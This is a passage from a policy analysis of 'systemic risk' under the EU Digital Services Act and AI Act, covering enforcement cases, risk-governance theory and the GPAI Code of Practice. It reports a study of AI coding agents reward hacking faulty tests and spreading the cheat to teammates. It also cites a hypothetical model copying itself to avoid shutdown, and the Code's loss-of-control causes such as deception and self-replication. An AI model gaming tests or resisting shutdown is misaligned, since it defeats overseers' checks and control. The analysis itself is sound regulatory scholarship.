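The duties apply to *very large platforms*, which under Article 33 are online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million average monthly users in the EU. This is about 10 percent of the population, and the Commission must adjust the number if the population grows or shrinks by 5 percent. The Commission designates each service and must end the designation if the service stays below the threshold for a full year. The AI Act has no comparable rule for a model that newer ones have overtaken.

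Article 34(1) lists these groups of risk:

- the spread of illegal content, including illegal goods on a marketplace;
- negative effects on fundamental rights, such as privacy, free expression and the rights of the child;
- negative effects on civic discourse, elections and public security;
- negative effects relating to gender-based violence, public health, minors, and people's physical and mental well-being.

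Article 34(2) lists five parts of a service that can contribute to these risks. Suppose people post false cancer cures on a video app with 50 million EU users. The app's recommender system may show more of these videos to anyone who watches one. Its content moderation may miss the Hungarian versions because few reviewers speak Hungarian. Its terms and conditions may permit unproven health claims, its advertising system may let sellers target patients, and its data practices may reveal who is ill. The company must also check whether fake accounts are promoting the videos.

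Article 35 requires "reasonable, proportionate and effective" measures against the risks. The company could stop recommending the videos and hire more reviewers, but it must consider how its measures affect people's rights. For example, deleting every video about cancer would also silence patients. The company must assess the risks every year and before it launches any feature that is likely to have a critical impact on them. Article 37 also requires an independent audit every year.

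### Lessons from finance

In *Elements for Effective Systemic Risk Assessment Under the DSA*, Broughton Micova and Calef (2023) reviewed research on finance and online platforms to see which ideas from finance could help apply the law. They wrote the study for CERRE, a Brussels think tank. The CERRE members that supported the project or contributed to it included Amazon, Google, Microsoft, and the French and British media regulators.

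The DSA uses the concept of systemic risk very differently from financial regulation. Financial regulators worry that firms will fail and stop providing their services, while the DSA deals with harm that a platform can cause when it is working as intended. For example, a social network can damage teenagers' mental health and still be very profitable. The idea that one failing firm can bring down healthy ones also doesn't seem to apply directly to digital markets, although some platforms matter so much that their failure could hurt many smaller services.

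Other financial ideas were more useful. Broughton Micova and Calef distinguish *core* players from *peripheral* ones and look at the links between them. A video of a shooting might first appear on a small forum with little moderation and reach millions only after users copy it to a large platform. Platforms can also depend on shared resources. If six of them use the same database to recognise terrorist videos, a video missing from it can get past all six. This is a common exposure, like the mortgage bonds that brought down Banks D, E and F in the earlier example. No platform can see the whole problem from its own assessment, so Broughton Micova and Calef suggest that examining shared resources may require coordination.

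They also borrow the idea of a *shock*, a single event that can start inside or outside the system and affect one participant or many. A terrorist attack that fills every platform with violent videos is an outside shock that affects many platforms, so they need to cooperate in responding. A harassment campaign by one platform's users starts inside the system and may stay on that platform, which can respond on its own. The idea doesn't fit an addictive video feed, which is a lasting feature of the service rather than an event.

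The most serious problem Broughton Micova and Calef identify is the lack of a benchmark for failure. A bank is insolvent when its debts exceed its assets, but no agreed number of false posts makes an election unfair. They found no EU consensus on what a good condition would be for many of the DSA's risks, and they recommend developing benchmarks gradually, with wide participation. Platforms published their first risk assessments in late November 2024, and CERRE's *Evaluating Systemic Risk Management Under the DSA* again discussed the need to establish what "good" looks like.

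### Enforcement without a benchmark

The Commission has enforced the DSA mainly by examining how well companies assess and reduce their risks. In May 2026 it fined the online marketplace Temu €200 million for breaching the risk-assessment duty alone. According to the European Commission's *Commission fines Temu €200 million for breaching the Digital Services Act* (2026), Temu had relied on general information about online shopping instead of evidence about its own service, and had not properly examined how its recommender systems and paid influencers could spread illegal products.

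The Commission had a benchmark in the Temu case because product-safety law already defines what makes a charger or toy dangerous. An independent organisation bought and tested products from Temu, and a very high percentage of the chargers failed basic safety tests. Temu had therefore seriously underestimated how often its customers would come across illegal goods.

The Commission accepted Temu's plan to correct its assessment in October. The Brussels Times' *EU forces Temu to act after €200m fine under European digital law* (2026) reports that the plan includes "reliable metrics" for checking whether Temu's measures work. Three weeks later, the Commission preliminarily found that Temu's measures against illegal products were also inadequate. AliExpress, a rival marketplace, received a larger fine of €550 million in July. Corder's *EU hits AliExpress with a record 550 million-euro fine* (2026)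 reports that the company had to submit a plan for assessing and mitigating its systemic risks.

The case against TikTok's "For You" feed is harder because no law limits how many sad videos a teenager can be shown. *Can the EU Make TikTok Take Responsibility for Its Rabbit Holes?* (Isola, 2026) describes the Commission's preliminary findings of 6 November about how the feed keeps recommending similar videos, which can lead users into long sequences about sadness, isolation or body image. The Commission found that TikTok had neither adequately assessed this danger under Article 34 nor taken effective measures under Article 35. It had already criticised the app's addictive design in February. TikTok called those earlier findings "categorically false and entirely meritless", as quoted in *The EU Wants to Label 'Addictive Design' a Systemic Risk* (Stokel-Walker, 2026).

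On 3 December the Commission issued preliminary findings against Meta over scam advertisements on Facebook and Instagram. The Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds Meta in breach of the Digital Services Act* (2026) states that Meta had identified the risk, but that it had remained largely unchanged over the company's first four annual assessments. TikTok and Meta can both still contest the preliminary findings against them.

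Companies now pay much more attention to AI in their risk reports. *5 Things to Know About the Digital Services Act 2026 Risk Reports* (Scott and Jahangir, 2026) found that most companies treated generative AI as an emerging threat in 2025 but considered it across all types of harm in 2026. Google added the risks that people use AI to think about suicide or form unhealthy relationships with chatbots. TikTok reported labelling 75.7 million videos as AI-generated in a year, but it was unclear whether this covered all the synthetic videos on the platform.

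A company that assesses its own risks can play down its part in a problem. X, for example, discussed synthetic sexual images mostly as a risk from AI tools elsewhere, even though the Commission was investigating X's own chatbot, Grok. Audits can expose weaknesses in these assessments, but they don't always change what a company does. Pornhub again refused to introduce age checks across its site, and its auditor rated it non-compliant on protecting minors for the second year in a row.

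### The two laws side by side

| | Digital Services Act | AI Act |
|---|---|---|
| Meaning of "systemic risk" | No definition, but a list of four groups | A definition, with examples only in the recitals |
| What triggers the duties | 45 million monthly EU users, followed by designation | High-impact capabilities, or designation by the Commission |
| Protected interests | Fundamental rights, civic discourse, elections, public security, public health, minors, well-being, and protection from illegal content and gender-based violence | Public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights and society as a whole |
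| Direction of spread | Mainly across a service's users | Down the value chain, to products built on a model and the people they affect |
| Impact on the market | Not required | Required |
| Independent audit | Every year | Not required by the Act |

The laws differ most in how they select companies, since a platform needs many users while a model can qualify before it has any. But the AI Act's wording is often close to the DSA's:

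| Digital Services Act | AI Act | Match |
|---|---|---|
| "due to their reach" (recital 75) | "due to their reach" (Article 3(65)) | Exact |
| "actual or foreseeable negative effects" (Article 34(1)) | "actual or reasonably foreseeable negative effects" (Article 3(65)) | One word added |
| "fundamental rights", "public security", "public health" (Article 34(1)) | The same three terms (Article 3(65)) | Exact |
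| "dissemination of illegal content" (Article 34(1)) | "dissemination of illegal, false, or discriminatory content" (recital 110) | Close |
| Risks "stemming from" a service's design, functioning or use (Article 34(1)) | Risks that "may stem from" a model's development, release or use (Article 55(1)) | Close |

In the DSA, "their reach" means the platforms' reach, so the first match further supports reading the phrase in the AI Act as the models' reach.

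The terms that make the AI Act's definition difficult to apply are "high-impact capabilities", "Union market" and "value chain". Article 34 of the DSA has no counterpart to them, so DSA practice is of little help with them.

### How much the AI Act borrowed

The Commission's original AI Act proposal of April 2021 came only four months after its DSA proposal, but it used the term "high risk" rather than "systemic risk" and applied it to particular uses of AI. *Regulating Foundation Models in the AI Act* (Kutterer, 2024) traces how general-purpose models, then often called foundation models, put pressure on this approach.

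In its 2021 proposal for the AI Act, the European Commission only asked suppliers of general-purpose models to cooperate with the companies that built systems on them. In December 2022 the national governments agreed to extend some of the high-risk requirements to general-purpose AI, but only where it might be put to a high-risk use. A developer could avoid these requirements by forbidding such uses in its terms. ChatGPT had appeared days before the agreement and soon had over 100 million users. In June 2023 the European Parliament proposed duties for foundation models themselves.

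The negotiators reached a deal on 8 December 2023 that added systemic risk as a new category. A developer could no longer avoid classification by forbidding certain uses, because the classification didn't depend on those uses. Kutterer, working from a leaked draft, concluded that the deal combined elements of the Parliament's and the governments' positions with parts of the DSA and the Digital Markets Act, the EU's competition law for the largest digital companies.

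The final text supports this account of mixed origins. The AI Act presumes that a model has a high market impact once it has 10,000 business users, the same number used in the Digital Markets Act. The AI Act also adds "reasonably" to the DSA's phrase about foreseeable effects. The word probably comes from the Parliament's 2023 text, which referred to "reasonably foreseeable risks" from foundation models.

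The negotiators may have settled on a special tier for the strongest models before they settled on its name. At a press briefing by the German Science Media Center (2023) on 7 December, the day before the deal, a speaker used "High Impact Foundation Models" and "Foundation Models with systemic risk" as alternative names for the same group. This is weak evidence because it comes from a single briefing.

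The AI Act's drafters very probably deliberately took the duty to assess and mitigate risks, and much of the wording about harm, from the DSA, because the matches are too close to be accidental and recital 118 refers directly to the DSA's risk-management rules. But the decision to select models by their capabilities came from elsewhere. The negotiators' reasons for choosing the term "systemic risk" remain uncertain, partly because the Commission proposal that guided the deal was not public when Kutterer wrote.

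Palumbo's *Systemic risk management as an emerging regulatory approach in EU digital legislation* treats the systemic risk duties in the DSA and the AI Act as one distinctive approach to regulation. This works well for the duties themselves. For example, the Temu decision shows AI developers that a regulator may reject a risk assessment based on general information about the industry. The DSA is much less useful for deciding whether a particular danger counts as systemic under the AI Act, because the AI Act sets conditions that the DSA doesn't have.

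### An AI assistant in a search engine

Both laws can apply when a very large platform uses a leading model. Suppose a company runs a search engine with 60 million monthly users in the EU and adds an assistant that answers questions above the search results. The assistant uses a model that the company developed itself and that is among the most advanced in the world. The search engine falls under the DSA, and the model falls under the AI Act's rules on systemic risk.

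An attacker might ask the assistant to write malicious software. The DSA requires the company to consider this danger to public security, and the AI Act probably does too if the model helps attackers much more than older models do. Recital 118 of the AI Act presumes that the company has met the Act's "corresponding" duties, because the DSA's risk-management rules already cover the model inside the company's search engine. The presumption ends if "significant systemic risks" that the DSA doesn't cover emerge and are identified in the model.

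The recital applies only to the extent that the model is part of the search engine. If the company also sells the model to software firms, it must still assess the risks of that use under the AI Act. The recital also leaves in place AI Act duties that have no real equivalent in the DSA, such as protecting the model from theft and reporting serious incidents to the AI Office.

The exception for new risks is also hard to apply, because a company that relies on the presumption might never run the tests that would reveal those risks. For example, a test might show that the model copies itself to another server to avoid being shut down. This risk fits the DSA's list poorly, so finding it could end the presumption. The recital makes more sense if the company must at least look for risks outside the DSA before relying on the presumption.

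The presumption also has a weak legal basis because it appears only in recital 118. Article 55 contains no exemption for models inside very large platforms, so a cautious company would still carry out the AI Act assessment and rely on the recital only to reuse its DSA work.

If the search company licensed the model from another developer, the developer would have duties under the AI Act and the search company would have duties under the DSA. The search company could test the assistant's answers, but it might know little about how the developer trained the model. It would be odd to presume that the developer had met its duties because a customer had assessed a search engine, but the recital doesn't expressly rule this out.

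Some risks fall under only one of the laws. If the assistant gives voters the wrong election date, the DSA covers this because its list of systemic risks includes negative effects on electoral processes. On the level reading, the AI Act doesn't cover it if older models make the same mistake equally often.

Neither law's systemic-risk duties would apply to a smaller competitor whose search engine has 30 million EU users and whose assistant runs on a modest older model, unless the Commission designated the model. If the assistant gave the wrong election date, it could still mislead millions of people. CMPF, a research centre on media freedom at the European University Institute, describes the combined rules as "multi-layered but fragmented", because the AI Act's duties for developers remain largely separate from what happens when content spreads.

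Google's AI Overviews answer questions above its search results. *What ChatGPT’s DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU* (Vermeulen and Lemoine, 2026) reports that the organisation AlgorithmWatch is investigating whether they reduce visits to news sites and so weaken media pluralism. AlgorithmWatch is using the right of access to platform data that the DSA gives approved researchers. The AI Act gives researchers no such right, and its definition of systemic risk covers media pluralism only as part of fundamental rights.

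### ChatGPT's designation

ChatGPT's search function has far more EU users than the DSA threshold requires. Search Engine Journal gives an average of about 159.1 million a month for the six months to 31 March 2026, up from the 120 million OpenAI reported the previous October. In February, the Commission hoped to decide on a designation by the end of March, according to Agence Europe's *ChatGPT could soon be designated as a ‘Very Large Online Platform’*. The Commission designated ChatGPT as a very large online search engine only on 31 August. OpenAI has until January 2027 to comply with the additional duties, according to the European Commission's *Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act*, so they did not yet apply in December 2026.

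Recital 118 will matter to OpenAI from January, when the DSA's strictest rules start to apply to ChatGPT, which uses models that OpenAI also sells to other businesses. It is less clear how much of ChatGPT those rules will cover. The Commission calls it a "hybrid service" because it can search the web but often answers without doing so. Vermeulen and Lemoine observe that the designation decision doesn't appear to separate these functions. They compare ChatGPT with Snapchat, which the Commission designated for its social network but not its messaging service.

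Article 34 also covers a service's "related systems", and Vermeulen and Lemoine think there is a case for including ChatGPT's chat function on that basis. If a user mentions suicidal thoughts and ChatGPT searches the web for a crisis line, the DSA's duty to assess risks to mental well-being clearly applies, but if it replies without searching, OpenAI could argue that the conversation falls outside the designated search engine.

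## Systemic risk in risk-governance research

Bank supervisors and platform regulators each apply "systemic risk" to a single industry. Researchers in risk governance, the study of how societies assess and manage dangers, use the term for almost any threat that could disable something a whole society relies on, including epidemics, power failures and the collapse of fish stocks.

### A wider meaning

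An early example is the OECD's report *Emerging Risks in the 21st Century* (2003), which defines a systemic risk as one that affects "the systems on which society depends", such as health, transport, the environment and telecommunications. The report focuses on natural disasters, technological accidents, infectious diseases, terrorism and food safety, and excludes financial markets. Under its definition, a storm that disables a country's telephone network is systemic even if it is a single event rather than a chain of failures, but a car accident is not, because its effect on society is isolated.

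Ortwin Renn, a German risk researcher who has written about systemic risk for more than two decades, came to think this definition was little more than a hint. In *Things are different today* (2017), Renn, Lucas and colleagues point out that it doesn't specify how large the impact must be or how much society must depend on the system. They also reject Kaufman and Scott's financial definition, the breakdown of an entire system, because it would cover one firm going bankrupt or even someone lighting a match.

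Their own account starts with the success of ordinary risk management. In Germany, fatal accidents at work fell from almost 5,000 in 1960 to fewer than 500 in 2014. Safety rules and insurance worked because governments and companies could estimate each danger and deal with it separately. They can't do this with climate change and pandemics, which arise from the interaction between many individual actions and the state of the whole system, which outside events can also disturb.

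The International Risk Governance Center (IRGC), a research centre in Lausanne, has a similar view. Its *Guidelines for the Governance of Systemic Risks* (2018) define systemic risk as the threat that individual failures, accidents or disruptions pose to a system through contagion. The guidelines concern *complex adaptive systems*, whose parts respond to each other and to their surroundings, so nobody can explain the whole by studying the parts separately.

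Overfishing, one of the IRGC's examples, shows why. Suppose the fish in a bay can replace at most 200 tonnes of catch a year. A healthy stock can last indefinitely if 19 boats take 10 tonnes each per year, but with 21 such boats it shrinks every year until nothing is left. No boat has increased its catch, and an inspector checking each boat separately would find nothing wrong. Trial and error doesn't help much either, because catches can stay good until the stock passes a *tipping point*, after which recovery may be impossible. Canada closed its northern cod fishery in 1992 after the stock collapsed.

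### The four marks

*Systemic Risks as Challenge for Policy Making in Risk Governance* (Klinke and Renn, 2006) gives the best-known list of characteristics of systemic risks: complexity, uncertainty, ambiguity and ripple effects.

*Complexity* means that harm is hard to trace to its causes, because many causes act on each other. On 28 April 2025, mainland Spain and Portugal lost electrical power. In findings published by ENTSO-E (2026), the association of European grid operators, an expert panel attributed the blackout to interacting factors, including oscillations in the grid, gaps in voltage control, and generators that disconnected in Spain.

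*Uncertainty* is a lack of confidence in the estimated link between cause and effect. It can come from poor measurements, ignorance or chance. One of Klinke and Renn's examples is the West Antarctic ice sheet, where both the probability of a sudden change and the extent of the damage were uncertain.

*Ambiguity* means that people can accept the same facts and still reasonably disagree about what those facts mean. For example, most analysts agree that pesticide residues in food pose an extremely low risk to health, but many people still want strict rules.

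*Ripple effects* are consequences that spread beyond the place or field where the harm began. COVID-19 began as a health problem, then closed schools and factories and interrupted trade. The Society for Risk Analysis' *Systemic Risks of Pandemics* (2020) describes the pandemic as a systemic risk because it threatened essential systems and its effects spread across an interconnected world.

These characteristics are more useful for describing systemic risks than for testing whether a risk is systemic. Complexity and ripple effects concern how harm occurs, while uncertainty and ambiguity concern what people know or agree on. Klinke and Renn acknowledge that simple, almost certain risks can also be controversial. Pesticide residues, for example, are ambiguous without being especially complex. Klinke and Renn also don't specify how much of any characteristic a risk must have to count as systemic.

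The list has also changed. In 2017 Renn and his co-authors described systemic risks as global, highly interconnected, non-linear and subject to chance. The Iberian blackout would probably not count as global. *Systemic Risks from Different Perspectives* (2020), which Renn also co-wrote, returned to something close to the 2006 list. Every version includes some form of interconnection, so it is the most useful point of comparison with the AI Act.

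### Four dimensions and four levels

Hacker and colleagues adapt this research to AI. From definitions in finance, complexity science, nuclear safety and other fields, they derive four dimensions of systemic harm:

- its scale and scope;
- whether it is *collective*, meaning worse than the sum of the harms to individuals;
- whether it may be irreversible;
- whether the links between parts let it spread in ways that nobody can fully predict.

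False statements by chatbots show how the dimensions work. ChatGPT once falsely linked a Norwegian man to the murder of children. This harmed him seriously, but Hacker and colleagues would not call the harm systemic if such cases remained exceptional. If AI systems produced so many convincing falsehoods that people stopped trusting court evidence or the news, the harm would be collective, and correcting each falsehood might not restore that trust.

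Hacker and colleagues distinguish four levels at which systemic risks can arise. Article 55 of the Act imposes duties on the provider of each model, so it matters whether a provider could discover the risk by examining its own model.

| Level | Example | Could the provider discover it alone? |
|---|---|---|
| Single model | The same bias appears in hundreds of products built on one model | Mostly, by testing the model |
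| Several models | Trading models with similar training data all sell at once | No, it would need to know how the other models behave |
| Model and platform | Grok produces sexual images of people without their consent, at scale on X | Partly, but the spread depends on the platform |
| Model and institution | Police software learns from biased records and sends patrols to the same districts | Only partly, because the harm depends on how the police use it |

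Hacker and colleagues apply all four dimensions of their framework to their examples, but they set no threshold for how large or how irreversible a harm must be. A regulator could use the framework to find risks that the Act overlooks, but would still need another rule to decide which of them justify legal duties.

### Does the Act use the wrong name?

Hacker and colleagues argue that the AI Act contradicts decades of research when it defines systemic risk by the advanced capabilities of single models, because systemic risks arise from interactions between the parts of a system. If they are right about both the Act and systemic risk, the Act uses an established term for something else.

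#### Where systemic risks come from

Much of the research supports the claim that systemic risk arises from interactions. *Systemic Risks* (Lucas, Renn and Jaeger, 2018) argues that the standard method of risk assessment, which breaks a problem into parts, doesn't work for systemic risks, and that analysts must focus on how the parts depend on each other. A later OECD text describes systemic risk as emerging from complex interactions among individual elements or agents, and notes that some researchers therefore call it "network risk".

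But the claim is too strong if it means that the properties of a single part don't matter. The OECD's 2003 definition doesn't require interaction, and it includes terrorism, which shows that a systemic risk can start with a deliberate act. Research on bank failures has long studied firms that are "too big to fail". *Toward a framework for systemic multi-hazard and multi-risk assessment and management* describes both the failure of a single element and other elements' dependence on it as central to the analysis. Even Hacker and colleagues' list begins with the failure of a single model.

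The claim is more convincing in a weaker form, in which a single part can cause a systemic risk but the amount of damage depends on that part's connections to the rest of the system. The earlier comparison between a model used by hairdressers and one used by hospitals fits this weaker form.

#### What the value chain adds

The claim about the Act is also only partly right. Article 3(65) ties the risk to high-impact capabilities, but it requires that the risk can spread across the value chain, so the definition still includes some interaction. In the earlier example of the faulty login pages, the flaw reaches patients and shoppers only because software firms use the model and hospitals and shops use the firms' products.

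However, the value chain is a narrow kind of network. It runs from one model to many products and users, while the systems that Renn and the IRGC describe also have feedback loops and links between parts at the same level. Suppose a hospital's purchasing agent runs on one company's model and a supplier's sales agent on another's. The agents react to each other and push the price of a medicine far above its normal level. Neither model is part of the other's value chain. The harm might still meet the definition, since the hospital and its patients belong to at least one of the chains, but neither provider would find the problem by testing its own model.

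Carey identifies a related gap. The Act recognises systemic risk in the model, but the harm usually occurs in a system built with it, and that system may escape close supervision unless it falls into a high-risk category. The purchasing agent is such a system, because buying medicines is not a use listed in Annex III. The hospital's software supplier would therefore probably not owe the high-risk duties.

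#### Someone has to carry the duties

A defender of the Act can reply that a law has to impose duties on a person or company that can run tests, fix faults and pay fines, and that it can't impose them on an interaction. Research on risk governance supports this. The IRGC warns that responsibility for systemic risks is often so widely distributed that nobody has the authority to act on the whole, even though everyone looks after a part. The OECD likewise named "defining clearly who is in charge of safety" as a major issue for the future. Model providers are a sensible choice because they know most about their models and can change them.

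This is a good reason to give duties to providers, but a poor reason to define systemic risk by the capabilities of their models. Hacker and colleagues want the Act to separate the question of what systemic risk is from the question of which models should carry extra duties. Legislators could define systemic risk broadly and then limit the extra duties to some models, for example by setting a threshold for training compute, capability score or company size. Such a limit would spare small companies or save the regulator's time, without implying that other models can't cause systemic risks.

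Even if the Act places duties on the right parties, somebody has to monitor the risk across all models. In the bay, a government can sensibly place catch limits on boat owners, but it can only set the right limits if somebody counts the fish. For AI, the best candidate for this role is the AI Office. Article 55 requires every provider of a model with systemic risk to report serious incidents to the Office, so it could notice that several incidents with different models have a common cause. The Act does not make any provider responsible for looking for such patterns.

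The Act does use the term more narrowly than most of this research, but the objection is wrong that the Act ignores connections altogether. Its definition allows for harm that spreads from a model to the people who depend on it, though it is much less useful for dangers that arise between models.

### Cheating that spreads between agents

An experiment from November 2026 gives some idea of how much an assessment can miss when it examines a model alone. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) studied AI agents that cheat on programming tasks by *reward hacking*, which means getting a passing score by exploiting a flaw in the grading. Each task had one faulty test that no correct program could pass. The instructions told agents not to write code for particular test inputs, and to stop and explain if they couldn't complete the task. An honest agent therefore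 had to fail the test or report the fault, but an agent could cheat by writing code that returned the wrong answer the test expected.

Vaid ran 17 preregistered experiments with six frontier models, fixing the design and predictions of each in advance. The experiments used 20,111 agents, counting an agent once for each round it worked. Fourteen of the experiments used only gpt-5.6-luna, an OpenAI model. When that model's agents worked alone, 7 percent cheated. Vaid then put agents in teams with a shared record of their teammates' work. Of the agents that saw a cheat in the record that the automatic check had accepted, 94 percent cheated, compared with 4 percent of those that saw only honest work.

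Rejecting a cheat did not reliably stop other agents from cheating. In one experiment, an AI reviewer approved only one of 172 cheats, and nearly all of them were labeled "rejected", but 59 of the 172 agents who then saw a cheat still cheated.

Vaid built 12 networks of 256 agents to see how far cheating would spread. Each agent could see the previous work of six neighbours. One planted agent cheated in every round, 64 planted agents were always honest, and no work carried an "accepted" label. Of the agents with at least one cheating neighbour, 44 percent cheated, compared with 2 percent of the rest. On the first programming problem, the share of cheaters rose from 11 percent in the first round after the planted cheat to 30 percent three rounds later. When the honest agents posted warnings that the test was faulty, the share reached only 12 percent.

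The spread was not inevitable, since none of the 3,055 agents in the networks cheated on a second problem. Copying was also not the only cause of cheating. In a separate experiment, 14 percent of agents cheated after seeing six honest teammates fail, while none cheated after seeing an empty record. The comparison between 44 and 2 percent therefore doesn't prove contagion by itself. Vaid found stronger evidence by varying the number of accepted cheats in the shared record. Going from none to one raised the share of gpt-5.6-luna agents that cheated from 44 to 96 percent.

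#### What this means for testing models singly

The same model with the same training looked fairly safe alone but unreliable in a team. A provider that tested only single agents could honestly report a low rate of cheating to the AI Office and still badly underestimate how much cheating its customers would see. Vaid recommends that evaluations let agents see the graded work of other agents.

A provider could do this without any change to the Act. All of Vaid's networks ran on a single model, so OpenAI could have built them itself as part of an Article 55 evaluation. OpenAI would find it much harder to learn how its agents behave alongside several rivals' models. The AI Office is better placed to arrange tests of mixed groups, since it can demand access to models from different providers.

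The results also show that the cheating depended on the individual model, not on interaction alone. Claude Opus 5.5, made by Anthropic, saw an accepted cheat in 84 cases and reported the faulty test every time. Requiring each provider to train its model to resist bad examples could therefore reduce a risk that appears only in groups.

This risk is less clearly "systemic" under the Act. Cheating on a programming test harms nobody by itself, though the same habit could put faulty code into products that many people use. The greater difficulty is that the Act requires the risk to be specific to high-impact capabilities. A single accepted cheat raised the rate from 9 to 86 percent for gpt-4.1, an older model, but only from 17 to 58 percent for the newer gpt-5.6-terra. On the level reading, a provider could argue that its newest model is no more dangerous in this respect than its old one. The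 Commission could answer, as with the login pages, that customers leave the work unchecked only because the newest agents are so capable.

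## How the Code of Practice sorts systemic risks

Article 55 requires providers to assess and mitigate systemic risks but doesn't list them. For providers that sign the Code of Practice, Appendix 1 of its safety chapter sets out what those risks are. *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, by Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, divides the appendix into types of risk, characteristics that make a risk systemic, possible sources of risk, and four specified risks that every signatory must assess.

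### Types of risk

Appendix 1.1 bases five types of risk on the five interests in Article 3(65): risks to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights and society as a whole. The types overlap. An attack on a water company's computers, for example, could endanger both public health and public security.

The appendix also gives about a dozen examples. Many, such as major accidents and harm to democratic processes, also appear in Recital 110. Others are less obvious, including public mental health, concentration of power and "non-human welfare". Signatories must draw on these examples when they look for systemic risks, but an example only counts as a systemic risk if it has the right characteristics.

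### Characteristics

Appendix 1.2 lists three essential characteristics, all from Article 3(65): specificity to high-impact capabilities, significant impact on the Union market, and the potential for that impact to spread across the value chain. The appendix adds six contributing characteristics, shown here with invented examples:

| Contributing characteristic | Example |
|---|---|
| Grows with capabilities | A better model finds software flaws that earlier models missed |
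| Grows with reach | Bad tax advice does more damage with 50 million users than with 5,000 |
| High velocity | An automated attack hits thousands of firms before they can install a fix |
| Compounding or cascading | A power failure stops hospitals and card payments |
| Hard or impossible to reverse | An engineered virus keeps spreading after the police catch its makers |
| Asymmetric impact | One person does damage that used to take a large team |

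The Code doesn't specify how many contributing characteristics a risk needs or how much each counts. The sensible reading is that a risk must have every essential characteristic to be systemic, however many contributing ones it has. The contributing characteristics can then help in doubtful cases, such as when a signatory can't tell whether an impact is "significant". Cascading effects, which Klinke and Renn treated as a mark of systemic risk, are a contributing characteristic in the Code and therefore optional.

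### Sources

Appendix 1.3 gives a non-exhaustive list of 37 possible sources of systemic risk. Fourteen are capabilities, such as operating autonomously or evading human oversight. Ten are propensities, such as discriminatory bias or a tendency to seek power. The other 13 are *affordances* (what a model's setup allows it to do) and features of the model's surroundings. They include access to tools, the number of users and how easily someone could remove the safeguards.

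The faulty login pages from the earlier example involve all three groups, because human oversight is low as well. A signatory that tested only capabilities would find that the model programs very well but would miss the danger.

Many of the listed capabilities, such as planning ahead or learning new tasks, are also ones customers pay for. *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (Oliver, Peukert and colleagues, 2025) proposed a recital explaining that a model with these capabilities doesn't necessarily pose a systemic risk. The final recitals don't include it.

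### The four specified risks

*Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN)* risks come from models enabling attacks or accidents. A model can significantly lower the barriers for malicious actors, for example by guiding someone with no laboratory training through making a nerve agent. It can also significantly increase the damage an attack could do, for example by helping skilled biologists make a virus more contagious. The definition covers every stage from design and acquisition to release and use. Because it includes accidents, it could also cover a case where a well-meaning researcher follows a model's bad advice and lets a pathogen escape.

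*Loss of control* means "humans losing the ability to reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model". Because of the word "reliably", a model that obeys 99 shutdown commands out of 100 could still pose this risk. The risk can arise without anyone misusing the model. The possible causes listed in the Code include deception, self-replication, resistance to changes in the model's goals, and models that create or improve other AI systems on their own.

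*Cyber offence* is the risk that a model enables large-scale, sophisticated cyberattacks, including on critical infrastructure. As with weapons, a model can help more people attack or help attackers do more damage. It might find vulnerabilities automatically, write the code to exploit them or run many attacks at once. The faulty login pages probably fall outside this definition, because guessing a predictable reset code is not a sophisticated attack. A signatory would have to identify that danger separately, as a risk to critical sectors or infrastructure.

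*Harmful manipulation* is the strategic distortion of people's behaviour or beliefs. It targets large populations or high-stakes decision-makers through persuasion, deception or personalised messages. A government might use a model to hold separate conversations with a million foreign voters, or to win the trust of one central banker over several months. The Code particularly emphasises long conversations and influence that people can't reasonably detect. A chatbot that gets an election date wrong doesn't fit the definition, because the mistake isn't strategic.

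The Code treats all four risks as systemic without arguing that each meets every condition in Article 3(65), and a voluntary code can't widen the Act's definition.

### How a risk gets onto the list

Measure 2.1 of the Code has two tracks. On the *compulsory track*, a signatory must include the four specified risks, even if it believes that its model is hopeless at chemistry. On the *search track*, it looks for other systemic risks in three steps:

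1. It compiles a list of risks that the model could pose and that could be systemic, based on the five types.
2. It analyses the characteristics and sources of each one.
3. It decides which of them are systemic risks.

When compiling this list, the signatory must take into account research and other general information, what it learns from monitoring its models after release, and serious incidents and near misses, including those involving similar models. It must also consider relevant information from the AI Office and the scientific panel.

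From then on, the signatory handles every risk on the list in mostly the same way. It develops scenarios of how the harm could happen, tests the model, and estimates how likely and how severe the harm would be. It must normally let independent outside experts test the model too. If a risk is unacceptable, the signatory must reduce it before going ahead.

The tracks differ in how a signatory decides what is acceptable:

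| | Specified risk | Any other systemic risk |
|---|---|---|
| Can the signatory leave it out? | No | Yes, if its analysis shows that the risk isn't systemic |
| Test of acceptability | Measurable tiers based on capabilities | The same, or other criteria if tiers don't suit the risk |
| What the AI Office receives | Results and reasons | Results and reasons, plus a description of the search |

For cyber offence, a signatory might define its tiers by what the model can break into without help, starting with a small website, then a company network, then the control system of a power grid. At least one tier must be beyond the model's current abilities. If the model has reached the company network tier, the signatory must apply the safeguards for that tier and estimate when one of its models will reach the power grid tier. Tiers like these would not suit discrimination well, so a signatory could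 instead set a maximum difference between the model's error rates for men and women.

A signatory that finds no additional risks must still describe its search in the report it sends to the AI Office. The Code doesn't expressly require that report to explain why the signatory rejected each risk it considered. But signatories must keep track of their key decisions, and the AI Office can ask for that information. The public may never see it, because signatories only have to publish summaries, and only where necessary to assess or mitigate systemic risks.

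### Emotional dependence on companion chatbots

Suppose a developer's newest model is one of the most advanced in the world and powers a companion app with 3 million users in the EU. Some users talk to their companion for five hours a day, stop seeing friends and panic when the service goes down. Must the developer treat emotional dependence as a systemic risk?

Dependence on chatbots clearly belongs on the list of candidate systemic risks, since public mental health is one of the Code's examples. Incidents with similar models also support including it. According to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), a growing number of wrongful-death lawsuits against companies including OpenAI and Google allege that chatbots encouraged or affirmed users' self-harm before their suicides. These are allegations, and self-harm isn't the same as dependence, but a developer could hardly ignore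 them.

The risk plausibly has two of the essential characteristics. People who become ill may miss work and need treatment, which could affect the market, and the harm passes from the model through the app to its users. It is harder to show that the risk is specific to high-impact capabilities, which is also required.

On the level reading of that condition, the developer has to compare the new model with an older one. It could give both models the same companion app, assign volunteers to one or the other at random, and measure how many become seriously dependent within six months. Here are three possible results:

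| Seriously dependent with the older model | With the newest model | What the developer could reasonably do |
|---|---|---|
| 3% | 8% | Include the risk |
| 8% | 8% | Drop it |
| 1% | 1.2% | Probably drop it, unless the difference is reliable and matters at this scale |

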